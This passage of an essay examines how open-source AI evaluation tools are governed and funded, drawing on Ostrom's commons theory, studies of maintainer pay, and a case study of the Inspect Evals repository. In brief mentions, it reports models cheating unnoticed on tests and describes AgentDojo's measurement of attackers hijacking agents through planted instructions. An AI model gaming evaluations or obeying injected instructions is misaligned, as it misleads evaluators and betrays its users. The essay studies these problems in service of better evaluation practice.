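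The legal basis of forking partly serves the purpose of the seventh principle, which protects users' freedom to organise. In Benkler's account, the state gives programmers control of their code through copyright, and they use that control to grant everyone irrevocable permission in advance. A sponsor who regrets releasing a tool cannot withdraw the copies already in use. Some licences, such as BSD, impose few conditions. The GPL requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release it on the same terms. Benkler compares this requirement to laws that make oyster fishers put material back on the beds for young oysters to settle on. Even under the GPL, a company that keeps its improvements for internal use need not contribute anything to the project.

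But leaving is difficult even though the licence allows it, because a fork takes the code without the project's name, its reviewers or the money that pays for trial runs. Forking an evaluation also makes its scores harder to compare. If two maintainers disagree about whether to count refusals as wrong answers, one of them might leave with a copy that ignores refusals. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 20 will then score 60 per cent on the original and 75 per cent on the fork, and readers of a published score will have to find out which version produced it. The split destroys some of the value that, on Rose's reasoning, came from everyone using the same test. Settling disputes inside the project therefore matters more for an evaluation than for a text editor, whose users can each pick the version they like.

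Unlike Ostrom's farmers, contributors to open software are often strangers with no land to lose if they leave. A light penalty works as a warning to someone who will be there next year, but it has little effect on a person who submits one careless test and never returns. A banned user may also come back under another name. These problems weaken graduated sanctions most, but they also weaken the mutual monitoring that made Ostrom's farmers willing to comply. They apply much less to maintainers and regular contributors, who have built a reputation under one name and may owe their jobs to it.

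Benkler adds that irrigation systems like the Spanish ones suit stable communities and familiar resources. They cope well with a dry year but badly with a shock such as a city spreading over the fields. Shocks are common in AI testing, since a new model can make a whole set of tests too easy. The person who knows how to replace those tests may be a newcomer, which is a reason not to give established members too much control over who takes part.

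The last difference is that users make the resource themselves. Fish breed without anyone's help, but people have to write software and update it so that it keeps working as the systems around it change. Schweik and English see abandonment, rather than over-harvesting, as the tragedy to avoid in open software. Quotas and closed seasons do little for a project if its main problem is finding someone to do the repairs. The resource's boundaries are also harder to define when any contributor can propose to enlarge it.

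This contrast works for fisheries but much less well for irrigation, since the farmers on the Bacarra-Vintar River had built their dam themselves. Ostrom's lessons from them about sharing out work still apply to open software, even if her lessons about sharing out water do not. Nested organisation also still applies, and none of the other differences weakens it, since people have to divide up a large body of code as they do a long river.

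### What programmers did with formal rules

In Schweik and English's first interviews, programmers regarded formal structure as an extra burden that hindered cooperation, and they kept their rules few and unobtrusive. Ruben van Wendel de Joode, a researcher at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, had already studied the question using all eight of Ostrom's principles. *Explaining the Organization of Open Source Communities with the CPR Framework* (van Wendel de Joode, 2004), where CPR stands for common-pool resource, presented early results and looked most closely at how communities resolve conflicts. Its main conclusions were that individual choice drives people in these communities and that formal mechanisms play only a limited part in solving the problems that the principles address.

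*The Institutions in a Digital Information Commons* (Van Wendel de Joode, 2006) gives the fullest description of the method. The study drew on observation of mailing lists, earlier literature and 60 in-depth interviews with people ranging from hobbyist programmers to commercial users. It examined five communities more closely: Apache, which makes web server software; Linux; Debian, which assembles a complete operating system; the programming language Python; and the database PostgreSQL.

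These communities had plenty of formal institutions, including foundations, licences and elected leaders. Their role was to protect the software from outside threats to its future availability, and Van Wendel de Joode counts them as boundaries in Ostrom's sense. They explained little about how people worked together inside the communities. Several communities had voting procedures, for example, but votes hardly ever settled a conflict or produced a collective decision. Many interviewees said they ignored the result and did what they thought best.

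Programmers instead coordinated much of their work through shared databases, which tracked development, and guidelines, which explained how to write the code. They could find out what others had done and understand it without calling a meeting. The doctoral thesis from this research, *Understanding open source communities* (Van Wendel de Joode, 2005), concluded that a small number of rules describing how individuals behave can explain how such communities are organised, while collective institutions cannot.

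This is good evidence that a famous project can run without much voting, but weaker evidence that formal rules are unnecessary, because all five communities in the study were successful and there were no failed ones for comparison. People can also easily ignore a vote when each of them can run a different version, but someone still has to decide what goes into the official release.

Research on Debian, one of the five, gives institutions a larger role. Mateos-Garcia and Steinmueller, in *The institutions of open source software*, argue that a community's rules and norms attract some people and discourage others. They say the way Debian distributed authority helped it grow, but the same institutions later led to conflict. If they are right, Debian's rules affected who took part and what they fought about, even if members paid little attention to votes.

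Individual choice is also a less reliable filter for evaluations than for ordinary programs. Someone who chooses a bad web server will probably notice when it fails, but someone who chooses a faulty evaluation may never learn that it is faulty. Some users also have an interest in the result. A company choosing between two versions of a test may prefer the one that makes its model look safer. Safety tools therefore need more collective checking than the projects Van Wendel de Joode studied, whether or not the tools' contributors take votes.

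### Hess and Ostrom's reply

Ostrom first took up the subject with legal scholars at a 2001 conference at Duke University, and her paper with Hess for the conference appeared in 2003. Benkler recounts their complaint that lawyers focused too much on the public domain and had not explained whether a commons was a right, something nobody had claimed, or something nobody managed. Ostrom and Hess also repeated her warning against confusing common property with open access, and stressed that use of a common-pool resource leaves less for others.

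By that definition, openly licensed code is not a common-pool resource, and Hess and Ostrom came close to saying so. In passages that Benkler quotes, they described digital information as "generally nonsubtractive", though subject to congestion. They called an analysis of the whole system of scholarly information "much more tenuous" than the analysis in *Governing the Commons*, because such information has fuzzy boundaries, users at every level from local to international and several layers of rule-makers. The criticism that Ostrom wanted to ration software like fish is therefore mistaken.

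Hess and Ostrom later applied her framework to libraries. Benkler objects that they had picked the easy case, since books, shelves, reading rooms and budgets can run short while the knowledge in the books cannot. He is right that a theory of libraries is not a theory of information. But the library is still a useful comparison for the upkeep of a safety tool, because readers can keep librarians too busy to repair the catalogue even though they don't use up the ideas in the books.

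Benkler also concedes that the study of Wikipedia's internal governance "benefits greatly" from Ostrom's line of work, though he thinks the theory of open commons is needed to explain why Wikipedia overtook Encarta, Microsoft's commercial encyclopedia. He expects the two approaches to overlap where a fairly closed group relies on a commons or contributes to it, and runs its own affairs without the state or the market. The reviewers of an evaluation repository fit that description much better than the thousands of people who may download it. Rose's later work also makes the two camps look closer. *Ostrom and the lawyers* (Rose, 2011) lists intellectual property among the three areas of American law whose scholars took most interest in Ostrom's book.

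The critics have a strong case on who may use the code, but a much weaker one on how its maintainers should organise themselves. The example of the road does not strengthen the weaker case. In *Open Access and Information Commons* (2016), Benkler explains that open commons deal with crowding mainly through queues and some form of governance, not through prices. Pull requests already wait in a queue, but waiting does not produce more reviewers. Benkler recognises that an open commons can also suffer from too little investment, and he treats who provides a resource as a separate question from who may use it. Governments build most roads and repair them with public money, while much free software has depended on people who choose to help.

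## The view that upkeep should be paid for, and how pay affects volunteers

People who want upkeep to be paid for see a safety tool as a public good, like a road, and nobody proposes to maintain roads by organising drivers to fill potholes. The tool's main users are AI laboratories and governments, which have money, but volunteers do much of the repair work in their spare time. On this view, better rules could divide the volunteers' hours more fairly but would not add many more.

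### The case for payment

Suppose repairing the scoring code in a set of evaluations costs $20,000 in skilled work, and the repair is worth $5,000 to each of ten laboratories. Together they would gain $50,000, but no laboratory will spend $20,000 to gain $5,000, and each may hope the others will act. If the repair were worth $30,000 to one laboratory, it would pay for the repair alone and the other nine would benefit for free.

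Companies will therefore tend to fix whatever affects them directly, such as a broken connection to their own model. They have much less reason to check whether an old test still gives correct scores, and a laboratory whose model gains from a scoring fault has a reason not to check. Volunteers fill some of these gaps, but they choose their own tasks and may well prefer writing a new test to rerunning many old ones.

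Payment fits Ostrom's second principle, that people should contribute in proportion to what they take, since the contributions at Törbel included fees as well as labour. Under this principle, a laboratory that runs a tool every day would owe more than a student who runs it once. The laboratory could contribute cash, engineers' time or free access to its models for trial runs. A grant from general taxation fits the principle less well, since taxpayers pay whether or not they use the tool.

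The difficulty is collecting the money. A village could keep a defaulter's cows off the pasture, but an open licence lets everyone use the code for free, so maintainers cannot make users pay. Laboratories will pay their share only if they choose to or a government makes them.

In *Resilient open commons* (2022), Luis Villa argues that open software will have to follow Ostrom's principles more closely as demands on developers' time grow. He wrote this for Tidelift, which had a commercial interest in the argument because it charged businesses for better-maintained open software and paid some of the maintainers. His reasoning also supports self-government, because a rule about what users may ask of maintainers would save maintainers time at no cost.

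### Neglected software in Debian

The claim that volunteers leave important work undone can be tested. Kaylea Champion and Benjamin Mako Hill of the University of Washington took as their example OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the traffic on the web. In early 2014 it had four core developers, all volunteers, when researchers discovered a serious security fault in it, known as Heartbleed. Champion and Hill (2021), in *Underproduction*, call software underproduced when its quality is low for its importance, and they set out a way to measure this in five steps:

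1. Collect pieces of software that can be compared. They took 21,902 packages from Debian, the volunteer-run operating system.
2. Measure quality. They used the speed at which people resolved bugs, drawing on the history of 461,656 bug reports and allowing for how serious each bug was.
3. Measure importance. They counted installations on 201,484 computers whose owners had agreed to share the information.
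4. Decide what a good match would look like. They assumed that the most widely installed package should also be the best kept, the second most installed the second best kept, and so on.
5. Measure how far each package departs from that match.

For the last step they ranked the packages from 1, the worst kept or least installed, to 21,902, and calculated

U = ln(importance rank ÷ quality rank).

A package with matching ranks scores zero. One that ranks 20,000 for importance but only 2,000 for quality scores ln(10), or about 2.3, and is underproduced. Champion and Hill called a package underproduced only when its entire 95 per cent credible interval, the range that probably contains its true score, was above zero. At least 4,327 packages, about 20 per cent of the total, met this test. The true number could be higher, because two-thirds of the packages had ten or fewer bug reports, often too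 few to judge them confidently.

As a check, they looked at how often someone other than the listed maintainer had updated a package, which Debian's members treat as a sign of trouble. Their model predicted about 0.05 such updates for a package with matching ranks and 0.5 for one of the most neglected. The check is not fully independent, since a popular package with slow repairs will attract outside help anyway.

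The method finds only relative neglect, so it would not show how severe the problem was if volunteers neglected every package equally. Slow repairs can also mean that the work is hard. Of the 30 most underproduced packages, 12 belonged to the systems that draw windows on a desktop, which are complicated to maintain. Champion and Hill also did not compare paid with unpaid maintainers, so their result is stronger evidence that packages are neglected than that paying maintainers would help.

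The same five steps would work for a repository of evaluations, but with a different measure of quality. Evaluations are prone to silent faults, which repair speed would miss because a test that nobody checked would have no slow repairs on record. It would be better to rerun each test on a known model and measure how far the score has moved from the published one. Maintainers could measure a test's importance by counting the published model reports that use it, though this would leave out the runs that laboratories and governments keep private. A test that ranked high for use and low for accuracy would be the first candidate for paid repair.

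More people may not be enough to solve the problem. *Sources of Underproduction in Open Source Software* (Champion and Hill, 2024), a follow-up study of 6,551 Debian packages, found that packages with more contributors had a higher risk of underproduction. Packages maintained by a declared team did no better than others. The extra contributors need not have done any harm, since packages in trouble may attract helpers, just as Indian villagers hired guards for forests that were already in decline. But the result gives little support to the idea that recruiting more contributors would fix a neglected repository.

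### What maintainers report about pay and quitting

Much of the survey evidence on maintainers comes from Tidelift, which headlined its 2024 results with the claim that paid maintainers do "significantly more critical security and maintenance work". Tidelift (2024) reported that 60 per cent of maintainers were unpaid, and that paid maintainers were 55 per cent more likely to follow important security and maintenance practices. According to heise online's *Many open source maintainers quit*, 22 per cent of the 437 maintainers surveyed had given up maintaining a project and another 38 per cent had considered it. About 48 per cent felt undervalued, and many complained that users expected others to solve their problems for free.

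The survey's comparison of paid and unpaid maintainers does not show that pay caused the difference. Companies tend to pay for software they depend on, and its maintainers might be more careful even without pay. The comparison is also the part of the survey that best served Tidelift's business, which included paying maintainers. In *Who's paying the maintainers?*, a company post about the same survey, Chris Grams lists Tidelift alongside donation programmes and employers as a source of maintainers' income.

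In an earlier survey, from late 2022, Tidelift asked why people quit. *Maintainer burnout is real*, published by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code and has since bought Tidelift, lists the leading reasons as competing demands from life and work (54 per cent), loss of interest (51 per cent) and burnout (44 per cent). Another reason, given by 38 per cent, was that they did not earn enough from the work to make it worthwhile. Pay was not the most common complaint, but a salary would also help someone whose day job leaves no time for maintenance. The share who had quit was 22 per cent in both surveys.

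Other figures on burnout add less evidence than they seem to. It's FOSS, a news site about open-source software, repeats a claim that 60 per cent of maintainers have considered leaving, but that figure also comes from Tidelift. The site also cites a 2023 survey by JetBrains, which sells programming software, in which 73 per cent of 26,348 developers had experienced burnout. The survey covered developers in general, and most of them may never have maintained an open-source project.

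These surveys leave little doubt that many maintainers work unpaid and that a good number quit. In Tidelift's 2024 survey, only 16 per cent of maintainers said they were unpaid and wanted to stay that way. Most unpaid maintainers would welcome money, but they cannot easily predict how it would change their own behaviour or that of other volunteers.

### Whether pay drives out other motives

Economists use the term motivational crowding out for cases in which a reward weakens someone's other reasons for doing a task. In 2003, Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole published a theory in which this can happen because the person offering money may know more about the task than the person doing it. The worker may take the offer as a sign that the work is harder or duller than it looks, or that the payer doubts the worker's commitment. If the worker loses more motivation than the money adds, the worker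 does less than before. Small payments are especially risky because they can reduce motivation in this way while adding little incentive.

The theory gives less reason to worry about paying for upkeep than about paying for new tests. Rerunning old evaluations is dull and few maintainers do it for pleasure, so pay has less enthusiasm to undermine. The risk is greater for someone who enjoys designing clever tests and, once paid, starts to regard it as a job.

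GitHub, the site that hosts much of the world's open software, has let people pay developers directly through GitHub Sponsors since 2019. Conti, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source*, compared developers who signed up to receive money with similar developers who did not. After the launch, those who signed up created 54 per cent more repositories. But after a first sponsorship, developers created 16 per cent fewer repositories than the pattern among unsponsored sign-ups would predict. They also opened fewer issues, which are reports of faults or suggestions for changes, while the number of code changes they made stayed about the same.

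One possible explanation was that developers felt let down by how little they received. Conti and colleagues tested this by looking at what happened when GitHub stopped matching up to $5,000 of a developer's first year of sponsorship. Activity did not fall, which led them to favour crowding out instead.

For a safety tool, that decline might do little harm. A developer who starts fewer projects but writes as much code may be looking after the old ones. In *Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software*, another 2023 study of the scheme, Medappa, Tunc and Li found evidence for this: sponsored developers reviewed more pull requests but did not submit more of their own. Reviewing is the work an evaluation repository lacks. But sponsored developers also asked and answered fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. Sponsorship also reduced the creation of new work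 among developers most involved in the open-source community.

Other studies found weaker effects. *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021) reports that activity rose only slightly and briefly after sponsorship, and that many of the developers it covers were dissatisfied with the amounts. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) reviews earlier research and notes that donations do not consistently lead to more development.

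The size of the payments may explain some of this. In *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships*, Hiltz and Ghaleb (2026) counted 40,549 accounts that gave money and only 7,343 that received it. They relied on public profiles, which do not keep a record of one-off gifts. GitHub reports larger totals in *$100 million for open source*, with over $100 million going to more than 70,000 recipients in seven years, but that is still only about $1,400 each. These studies are mostly about tips, so they offer little evidence about what happens when a funder pays someone a salary to maintain a tool.

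Better evidence on larger sums comes from Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which pays for work on widely used open software. In *Measuring the Invisible*, Domenech Burin (2026) studied 12 repositories from four of the fund's first projects, using 62 similar unfunded repositories to estimate what would have happened without the money. Code changes were about 2.4 times the expected level, and accepted pull requests about 2.8 times. The number of contributors hardly changed, so there was no sign that paid work had driven volunteers away or attracted new ones. New issues rose sharply, without a clear rise in the number closed. The estimates are very imprecise, and Domenech Burin, who works for the agency that runs the fund, takes them to show the direction of the effect rather than its size.

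Money can also affect people who do not receive it. In November 2013 Microsoft, Facebook and the security company HackerOne began to reward outsiders who found security faults in the programming language Python. Python's maintainers did not claim the rewards because of the conflict of interest. *Incentivizing Crowds and Intergroup Spillovers* (Zhou, Hui and Kwon, 2026) matched 75 of them with 75 maintainers of Java, a language outside the scheme, and followed both groups until 2019. Relative to the Java group, Python's maintainers filed 48 per cent fewer bug reports and 38 per cent fewer proposals for improvements.

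Zhou and colleagues think the outsiders had made the remaining bugs harder to find, and that maintainers who spent less time hunting for bugs had fewer ideas for improving the language. This explanation is more likely than wounded pride. The scheme did make Python more secure. A similar bounty for finding faults in evaluations might catch many scoring errors but leave maintainers knowing less about their own tests.

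A bounty could also seem unfair. curl's *Bug Bounty*, a guide from the project behind a widely used data-transfer tool, warns that a bounty pays the person who finds a problem while the volunteers who fix it get nothing. The guide adds that finding a security fault is usually the hard part and that most repairs are simple. Repairs to evaluations may be harder, because fixing a scoring rule can mean rerunning the test on several models and correcting published results.

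Thanks can also motivate people, and two experiments on Wikipedia tested this with awards that carried no money. Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, chose 200 of the most active 1 per cent of editors and gave a random half a "barnstar", a badge that editors award one another. Over the next 90 days, the median editor who received a badge was 60 per cent more productive than the median editor who did not.

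*Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2017) reports an experiment with newcomers to the German-language Wikipedia. Each month, Gallus drew 150 award winners at random from about 370 suitable candidates. The study covered 4,007 people. The award raised the share still active a month later by 20 per cent, and some of the effect lasted for a year. Winners were also more likely to take on tedious work behind the scenes.

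Random assignment makes this the strongest evidence that a reward can keep volunteers contributing. But neither experiment compared an award with a payment, so they do not show that money would have worked less well. A repository can thank its reviewers publicly at almost no cost, and probably should. Thanks may be enough to persuade a reviewer to give another evening, but few people can afford to work unpaid for weeks on a large test.

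Together, the studies suggest that pay can change which tasks people do and sometimes discourages them from creating new things. They provide little evidence that paying for maintenance will make volunteers leave. For safety tools, the safest use of money is to pay for review and repair, and to leave smaller tests mainly to people who enjoy writing them.

### Where the money comes from

Short-term funding helped one contributor to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, but he still needed longer-term support. Anthony Duong, a programmer who had maintained other open tools for AI safety research, asked for funding on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, gave $10,000 for a month of full-time work. When the month went well, he gave another $10,000, which he meant to last until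 longer-term funding arrived.

It had not arrived by the time Duong posted his next update. He had worked for seven months, five of them unpaid, and was asking for a third $10,000 while he looked for something more permanent. By then maintainers had merged 56 of his pull requests: 28 in the framework itself, 25 in Inspect Evals and three in related projects. He estimated that he was giving up an industry salary of about $15,000 a month, or $105,000 over the seven months. Donors had covered less than a fifth of that.

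Duong evidently did not lose interest when the money ran out, which is weak evidence against crowding out. But he had hoped to build a career in this work, and most people could not go five months without pay. A count of merged pull requests understates what he did, since he also investigated bugs without submitting a fix himself. A funder who judged people only by that count would encourage them to skip such work.

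Grants like his are one of four main routes by which money reached open tools in 2025 and 2026.

| Route | Example | What the funder asks in return | Main risk for upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government contract | The UK institute's support for Inspect Evals | Usually agreed services that the agency itself needs, and an account of the spending | The agency's priorities or budget change |
| Philanthropic grant | Duong's $10,000 instalments | A proposal, then enough visible progress to justify the next payment | Gaps between grants |
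| Company staff | NVIDIA's work on garak, Microsoft's on PyRIT | Work that suits the employer, often with control of the project | The employer moves its staff to something else |
| Public technology fund | The Sovereign Tech Fund's support for curl | Agreed packages of work over 6 to 24 months | Safety tools may not qualify |

Company staff are probably the easiest of these to arrange, because an employer can assign an engineer without a public tender or a grant committee. In a 2024 survey reported in the Linux Foundation's *A Treasure Trove of Data*, two in five organisations employed maintainers of open software, and 74 per cent of those said this brought them high value. The foundation depends on companies' membership fees, so it has reason to encourage such spending.

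The terms vary. Domenech Burin explains that a company may let its employees contribute to someone else's project, or share control of one with other organisations. If it hosts the project, it typically employs the maintainers, controls the intellectual property and asks outside contributors to sign a legal agreement. This route comes closest to Ostrom's second principle when the company is a heavy user. It is also the most exposed to conflicts of interest, since the company may be maintaining tests used to evaluate its own models.

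A public technology fund has less of a stake in the scores. The Sovereign Tech Fund's contracts start at €50,000, have no upper limit, and can pay for plain maintenance. Its contract with curl covered work on 122 known bugs. But the fund supports components that much other software depends on. Inspect might one day meet that condition, though a single test for deception almost certainly would not, even if it were important to a government's decision about a model.

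Government contracts and philanthropic grants can support tools that are less widely used. A government can pay for evaluations whose results it needs, much as it pays for road inspections. A donor can act faster than a government and take a chance on one person. Both usually commit money for a limited period, but evaluations need repairs for as long as people use them.

*Accountability in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2026), the report of a workshop for researchers and industry professionals, lists as an open question which kinds of funding can sustain long-term maintenance, whose benefits are spread widely and hard to measure. A funder could avoid part of the measurement problem by paying for routine tasks rather than results. A contract might require someone to rerun every widely used test each quarter, publish any change in the scores and answer each pull request within two weeks.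 It would pay directly for the dull work, and outsiders could easily check whether that work was being done.

Even with funding, the project would have to decide which tests count as widely used, whose pull request the paid reviewer reads first, and what happens when a volunteer disagrees with the reviewer's verdict. If the project has no rules for these decisions, the funder may end up making them.

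## Inspect Evals, 2024 to 2026: how one shared repository changed its rules

The people who run Inspect Evals have faced decisions like these since 2024, with a government institute paying for much of their time. At first they invited anyone to submit an evaluation. By late September 2026 they refused new evaluation code and took pull requests only from people they had approved in advance. They described many of the steps in between in a conference paper, a funding appeal and the project's guides, which makes this the best-documented case among the tools discussed here.

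### Launch and volunteer cohorts

Inspect Evals began in May 2024 as a collection of examples for the Inspect framework, according to its maintainers' *About the Register*. The official announcement followed in November. JJ Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* says the UK AI Security Institute had released the framework itself in May, so the first examples may have come out with it.

Allaire, who worked at the institute, argued for sharing evaluations on the grounds that many organisations had been keeping their own versions of the same benchmarks, duplicating one another's work and rarely having outsiders check it. The new repository, a joint project with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, offered dozens of tests. Some had been slow and complicated to set up, but users could now run them with a single command. More than a dozen people had already contributed, and Allaire asked for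 more.

Arcadia Impact's staff later recruited volunteers in groups. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes five-week cohorts in which one technical project manager supervised five to ten engineers. After a week of introduction, the volunteers wrote plans for what each test would cover, how it would score answers and how they would verify it. The manager and a fellow volunteer reviewed each plan before anyone wrote code, then reviewed the draft code. Volunteers also paired up to run each other's tests on part of the data.

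The volunteers were unpaid, but Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, supported the coordination of the cohorts, and the institute funded development and maintenance. Abbas and colleagues do not say outright that the managers were paid, but they thank four people for serving as maintainers and managers, at least two of whom had paid contracts. According to Arcadia Impact, one of these two, Matt Fisher, joined as a volunteer in July 2024 and became its main senior engineer, on contract, in January 2025.

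Abbas and colleagues conclude that the cohorts let contributions grow without a loss of quality. But they ran the programme themselves and do not report how many volunteers finished, how many came back or how many faults later turned up in their tests. Still, the pairs shared out some of the checking, the part of the work that peer production handles worst.

### Checking a test against its published score

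Contributors also had to show that their version of a test gave about the same results as the original. They ran a leading model on it and compared the score with the published one. Any difference of more than 5 per cent had to be investigated. These differences were fairly common, because researchers often don't report details such as the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary.

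The cost of running models limited this check. Contributors used the whole test if they could, but often used a random sample capped at $100 or 10 to 20 per cent of the questions. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that sampling adds noise and can miss rare but important cases.

The noise can easily exceed the tolerance. Suppose a model's true score on a large test is 70 per cent, and a contributor tries 100 questions. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

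√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 percentage points. Taking the tolerance as five points, a perfectly faithful copy of the test would fail the comparison almost one time in four. A faulty copy that lowered the model's true score to 62 per cent would still pass about three times in ten. The comparison could therefore catch a badly broken scorer, but often not a small error.

This made it important for people to read the logs as well. Reviewers looked for evidence that a leading model or a human could complete the tasks, since a broken tool can make a capable model look weak. This was especially important for agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task in many steps. These tests often have few tasks, and a model may fail all of them, leaving no score to compare.

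Models can also answer the same question differently each time. To decide how many repeats a test needs, Abbas and colleagues put 100 questions to a model ten times each. They measure how much the results vary within a question and how much the average results vary from one question to another. They then choose a number of repeats, K, that makes

variance within questions ÷ K

much smaller than the variance between questions. If the two variances were 0.10 and 0.12, for example, two repeats would reduce the first to 0.05, which is still substantial, while ten would reduce it to 0.01. But ten repeats cost ten times as much as one.

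Reviewers also had to redo the manual tests whenever someone updated an evaluation, so their workload depended on how many evaluations the repository already held as well as how many new ones arrived.

### The shortfall of autumn 2025

By September 2025 the repository held more than 90 evaluations. The institute had paid Arcadia Impact to manage it since January, and Arcadia valued the work so far at about £110,000. For September to November, Arcadia asked for enough money to increase its staff from 1.5 full-time posts to 3.0. It received enough for only 1.2, which it attributed to budget constraints and a new requirement to pay value added tax out of the contract. It then asked for a $50,000 bridge grant on Manifund.

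The team had set targets for routine work, which contributors had proposed and endorsed. It aimed to respond to bug reports and new pull requests within three days, and to give further responses on pull requests within 24 hours. Arcadia Impact estimated from past data that it needed at least 68 hours of engineers' time to meet these targets more than 80 per cent of the time, but it expected to have fewer than 45. The estimate of 68 hours excluded urgent requests and any growth in demand.

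The proposal does not specify the period these hours cover, but they are probably weekly. The working hours it lists for each member of staff total 109 to 133 a week, consistent with three 40-hour posts. At 40 hours per post, 1.2 posts would be 48 hours, close to the 45 that Arcadia expected.

If so, the team was short of at least 23 hours a week, a third of the 68 hours it needed. If all 68 were necessary just to keep up with incoming work, the team would have a backlog of about 300 hours after 13 weeks, which would take it more than six weeks to clear even if nothing new came in. The real backlog would probably have been smaller, since some of the 68 hours may be slack that lets reviewers respond quickly.

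The grant would raise the three-month budget from £53,000 to £90,000, enough for about three posts. Donors provided the full $50,000. Marius Hobbhahn, who had also funded Duong, gave $10,000, and Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the last $20,000. Both thought that a larger funder should take over.

Arcadia was raising money, so it had a reason to make the shortage look serious. It also published statements from satisfied contributors. One said reviews usually came within 24 hours, and Duong said five of his six pull requests got a review within three working days. Those statements describe review times before the cut took full effect, so they don't show that the warning was exaggerated.

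Users had more serious complaints about quality. Six staff at the UK institute and two at its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, sent detailed comments in September 2025. According to the feedback Arcadia had gathered, some users did not trust the tests and ran their own checks, which duplicated work. Some tests crashed, while others failed silently because a tool was badly configured or a model had cheated unnoticed. Updates to shared software could also break a test or change its behaviour without anyone noticing.

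Arcadia said it lacked the staff to prevent such problems. So paying for upkeep had not ended the shortage of review time, partly because the same small team had to answer contributors, handle urgent requests and improve old tests.

### The register of May 2026

On 8 May 2026 the maintainers stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Authors would keep the code in their own repositories, and Inspect Evals would list each evaluation in a register, using a small file that points to the code. The evaluations already in the repository, by then more than 120, stayed there.

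The Inspect Evals maintainers gave two reasons for changing the repository's rules. First, a single package made it hard to keep tests both stable and easy to install. If one test needs version 3 of a library and another needs version 4, a user cannot install both in the same place. Letting each test update to the newest version avoids that conflict but may change its scores. Second, thorough checks made the tests more reliable but discouraged people from contributing. The maintainers concluded that they could not keep putting every new test through a long review.

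They had seen other projects face the same difficulty. Helm, a tool for installing software on clusters of servers, once kept its community's installation packages in one repository. When the repository grew too large, authors moved the packages to their own repositories, and a central site listed the packages.

An Inspect Evals listing names one saved version of the author's code. A user downloads that version and installs it separately, so updating one test cannot break another. If the author later changes the code, the listing still points to the old version until someone submits an update. An edit to the author's repository therefore cannot change a score unnoticed, though software or data that the test relies on may still change.

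The user guide that Inspect Evals publishes for the register describes two rounds of checks on a submission:

- *Simple automated checks.* These always run. They confirm that the pull request adds no more than ten listings, that each file has the required fields, that the author's repository is public, that the named version exists and that the test does not clash with one already listed. Nobody can override a failure, so the contributor has to correct it.
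- *Review by Claude, Anthropic's AI model.* This covers new listings and significant changes. Claude checks that the promised tasks exist, that each has a dataset and a scorer, and that the description matches the code. It also looks for security risks such as the theft of passwords. A maintainer can override a failure, even on security. A warning that the test resembles an existing one does not block it.

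A contributor who thinks a block is mistaken can post the command "/appeal", which alerts the maintainers on Slack. The guide sets no deadline for a reply and does not require that an uninvolved maintainer decide the appeal.

The required checks do not include running the test on a known model and comparing the score with the published one. Claude confirms that a scorer exists but is not required to check that it marks answers correctly. The project's earlier quality standards became advice, and the maintainers planned to show how well each listing met them so users could decide for themselves.

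The register thus saves the maintainers time partly by leaving more checking to users, who had complained in 2025 about having to do it. Clear quality labels could reduce that burden if users trusted them. The change also makes authors responsible for maintaining their own tests, which is fairer to the central team. But an author who loses interest may leave a listing that points to outdated code.

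Results were also hard to verify under the old system. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) examined 124 evaluations in one saved version of the repository to see whether the available evidence was enough to reconstruct a published claim, such as which model did best. It was enough for only 14. Many of the other 110 may still run well. Usually, nobody had linked the necessary evidence to the claim, or the original results for the models being compared were missing.

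Even complete results can support more than one ranking. Qin and Tong reanalysed results from AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in the data it reads. By the published method, attacks succeeded about 21 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 2.0 and 27 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so Gemini looked safer. A second method, which also accounted for the agent's usefulness, reversed the order, giving 32 per cent for Gemini and 20 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Claude 3.5 did best by both methods. Qin and Tong treated the second method as disputed, but their comparison shows why a repository should keep the records behind a score as well as the code.

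### Pre-approved contributors

After the change in May 2026, Inspect Evals still welcomed bug fixes from the community for evaluations already in the repository, according to its updated *Technical Contribution Guide*. Contributors had to open an issue, write automated tests for any substantial change and try the evaluation on a few examples. If a fix could affect scores, they also had to give the evaluation a new version number. An AI model did a first review, and contributors could expect a review of their pull request within a couple of days.

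The guide encourages contributors to use AI coding agents, but a person has to review and test the code before submitting it. An agent may open a pull request only as a draft, which the contributor must read before marking it ready for review. A human has to write any reply to a human reviewer, because the maintainers do not want to talk to an AI without knowing it. AI may write the first description of a pull request and answer comments labeled as AI. The maintainers promise to label their own AI comments in return.

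These rules are meant to save reviewers from reading code that nobody else has read. But they rely on contributors' honesty, because a reviewer cannot easily tell whether a contributor has checked an agent's work. The guide sets no penalty for breaking the rules.

The open invitation had ended by 25 September 2026, when version 0.22.0 was released. A notice on its package page, the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), states that the project accepts pull requests only from pre-approved contributors. The notice doesn't give a starting date, so the rule may have begun earlier. It also doesn't give a reason or explain how to gain approval. The same notice appears in the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November.

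The rule came with no stated reason, so it is not evidence that careless or machine-written code had overwhelmed the reviewers, or that the project had run out of money.

Anyone else who finds a fault can open an issue and upload logs that demonstrate it. The maintainers use the logs to judge how serious the fault is and what caused it. Logs are better evidence than a vague complaint, but this process leaves more of the repair work to the maintainers and approved contributors. Duong wrote in his Manifund update that he fixed open issues in Inspect Evals when he was stuck on his work for the framework. Someone who wanted to do the same now would need approval first.

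The page still invites everyone to add tests to the register, although the register's user guide tells authors to do so with a pull request. *About the Register* tells them to open an issue instead, which may be how people without approval can add tests.

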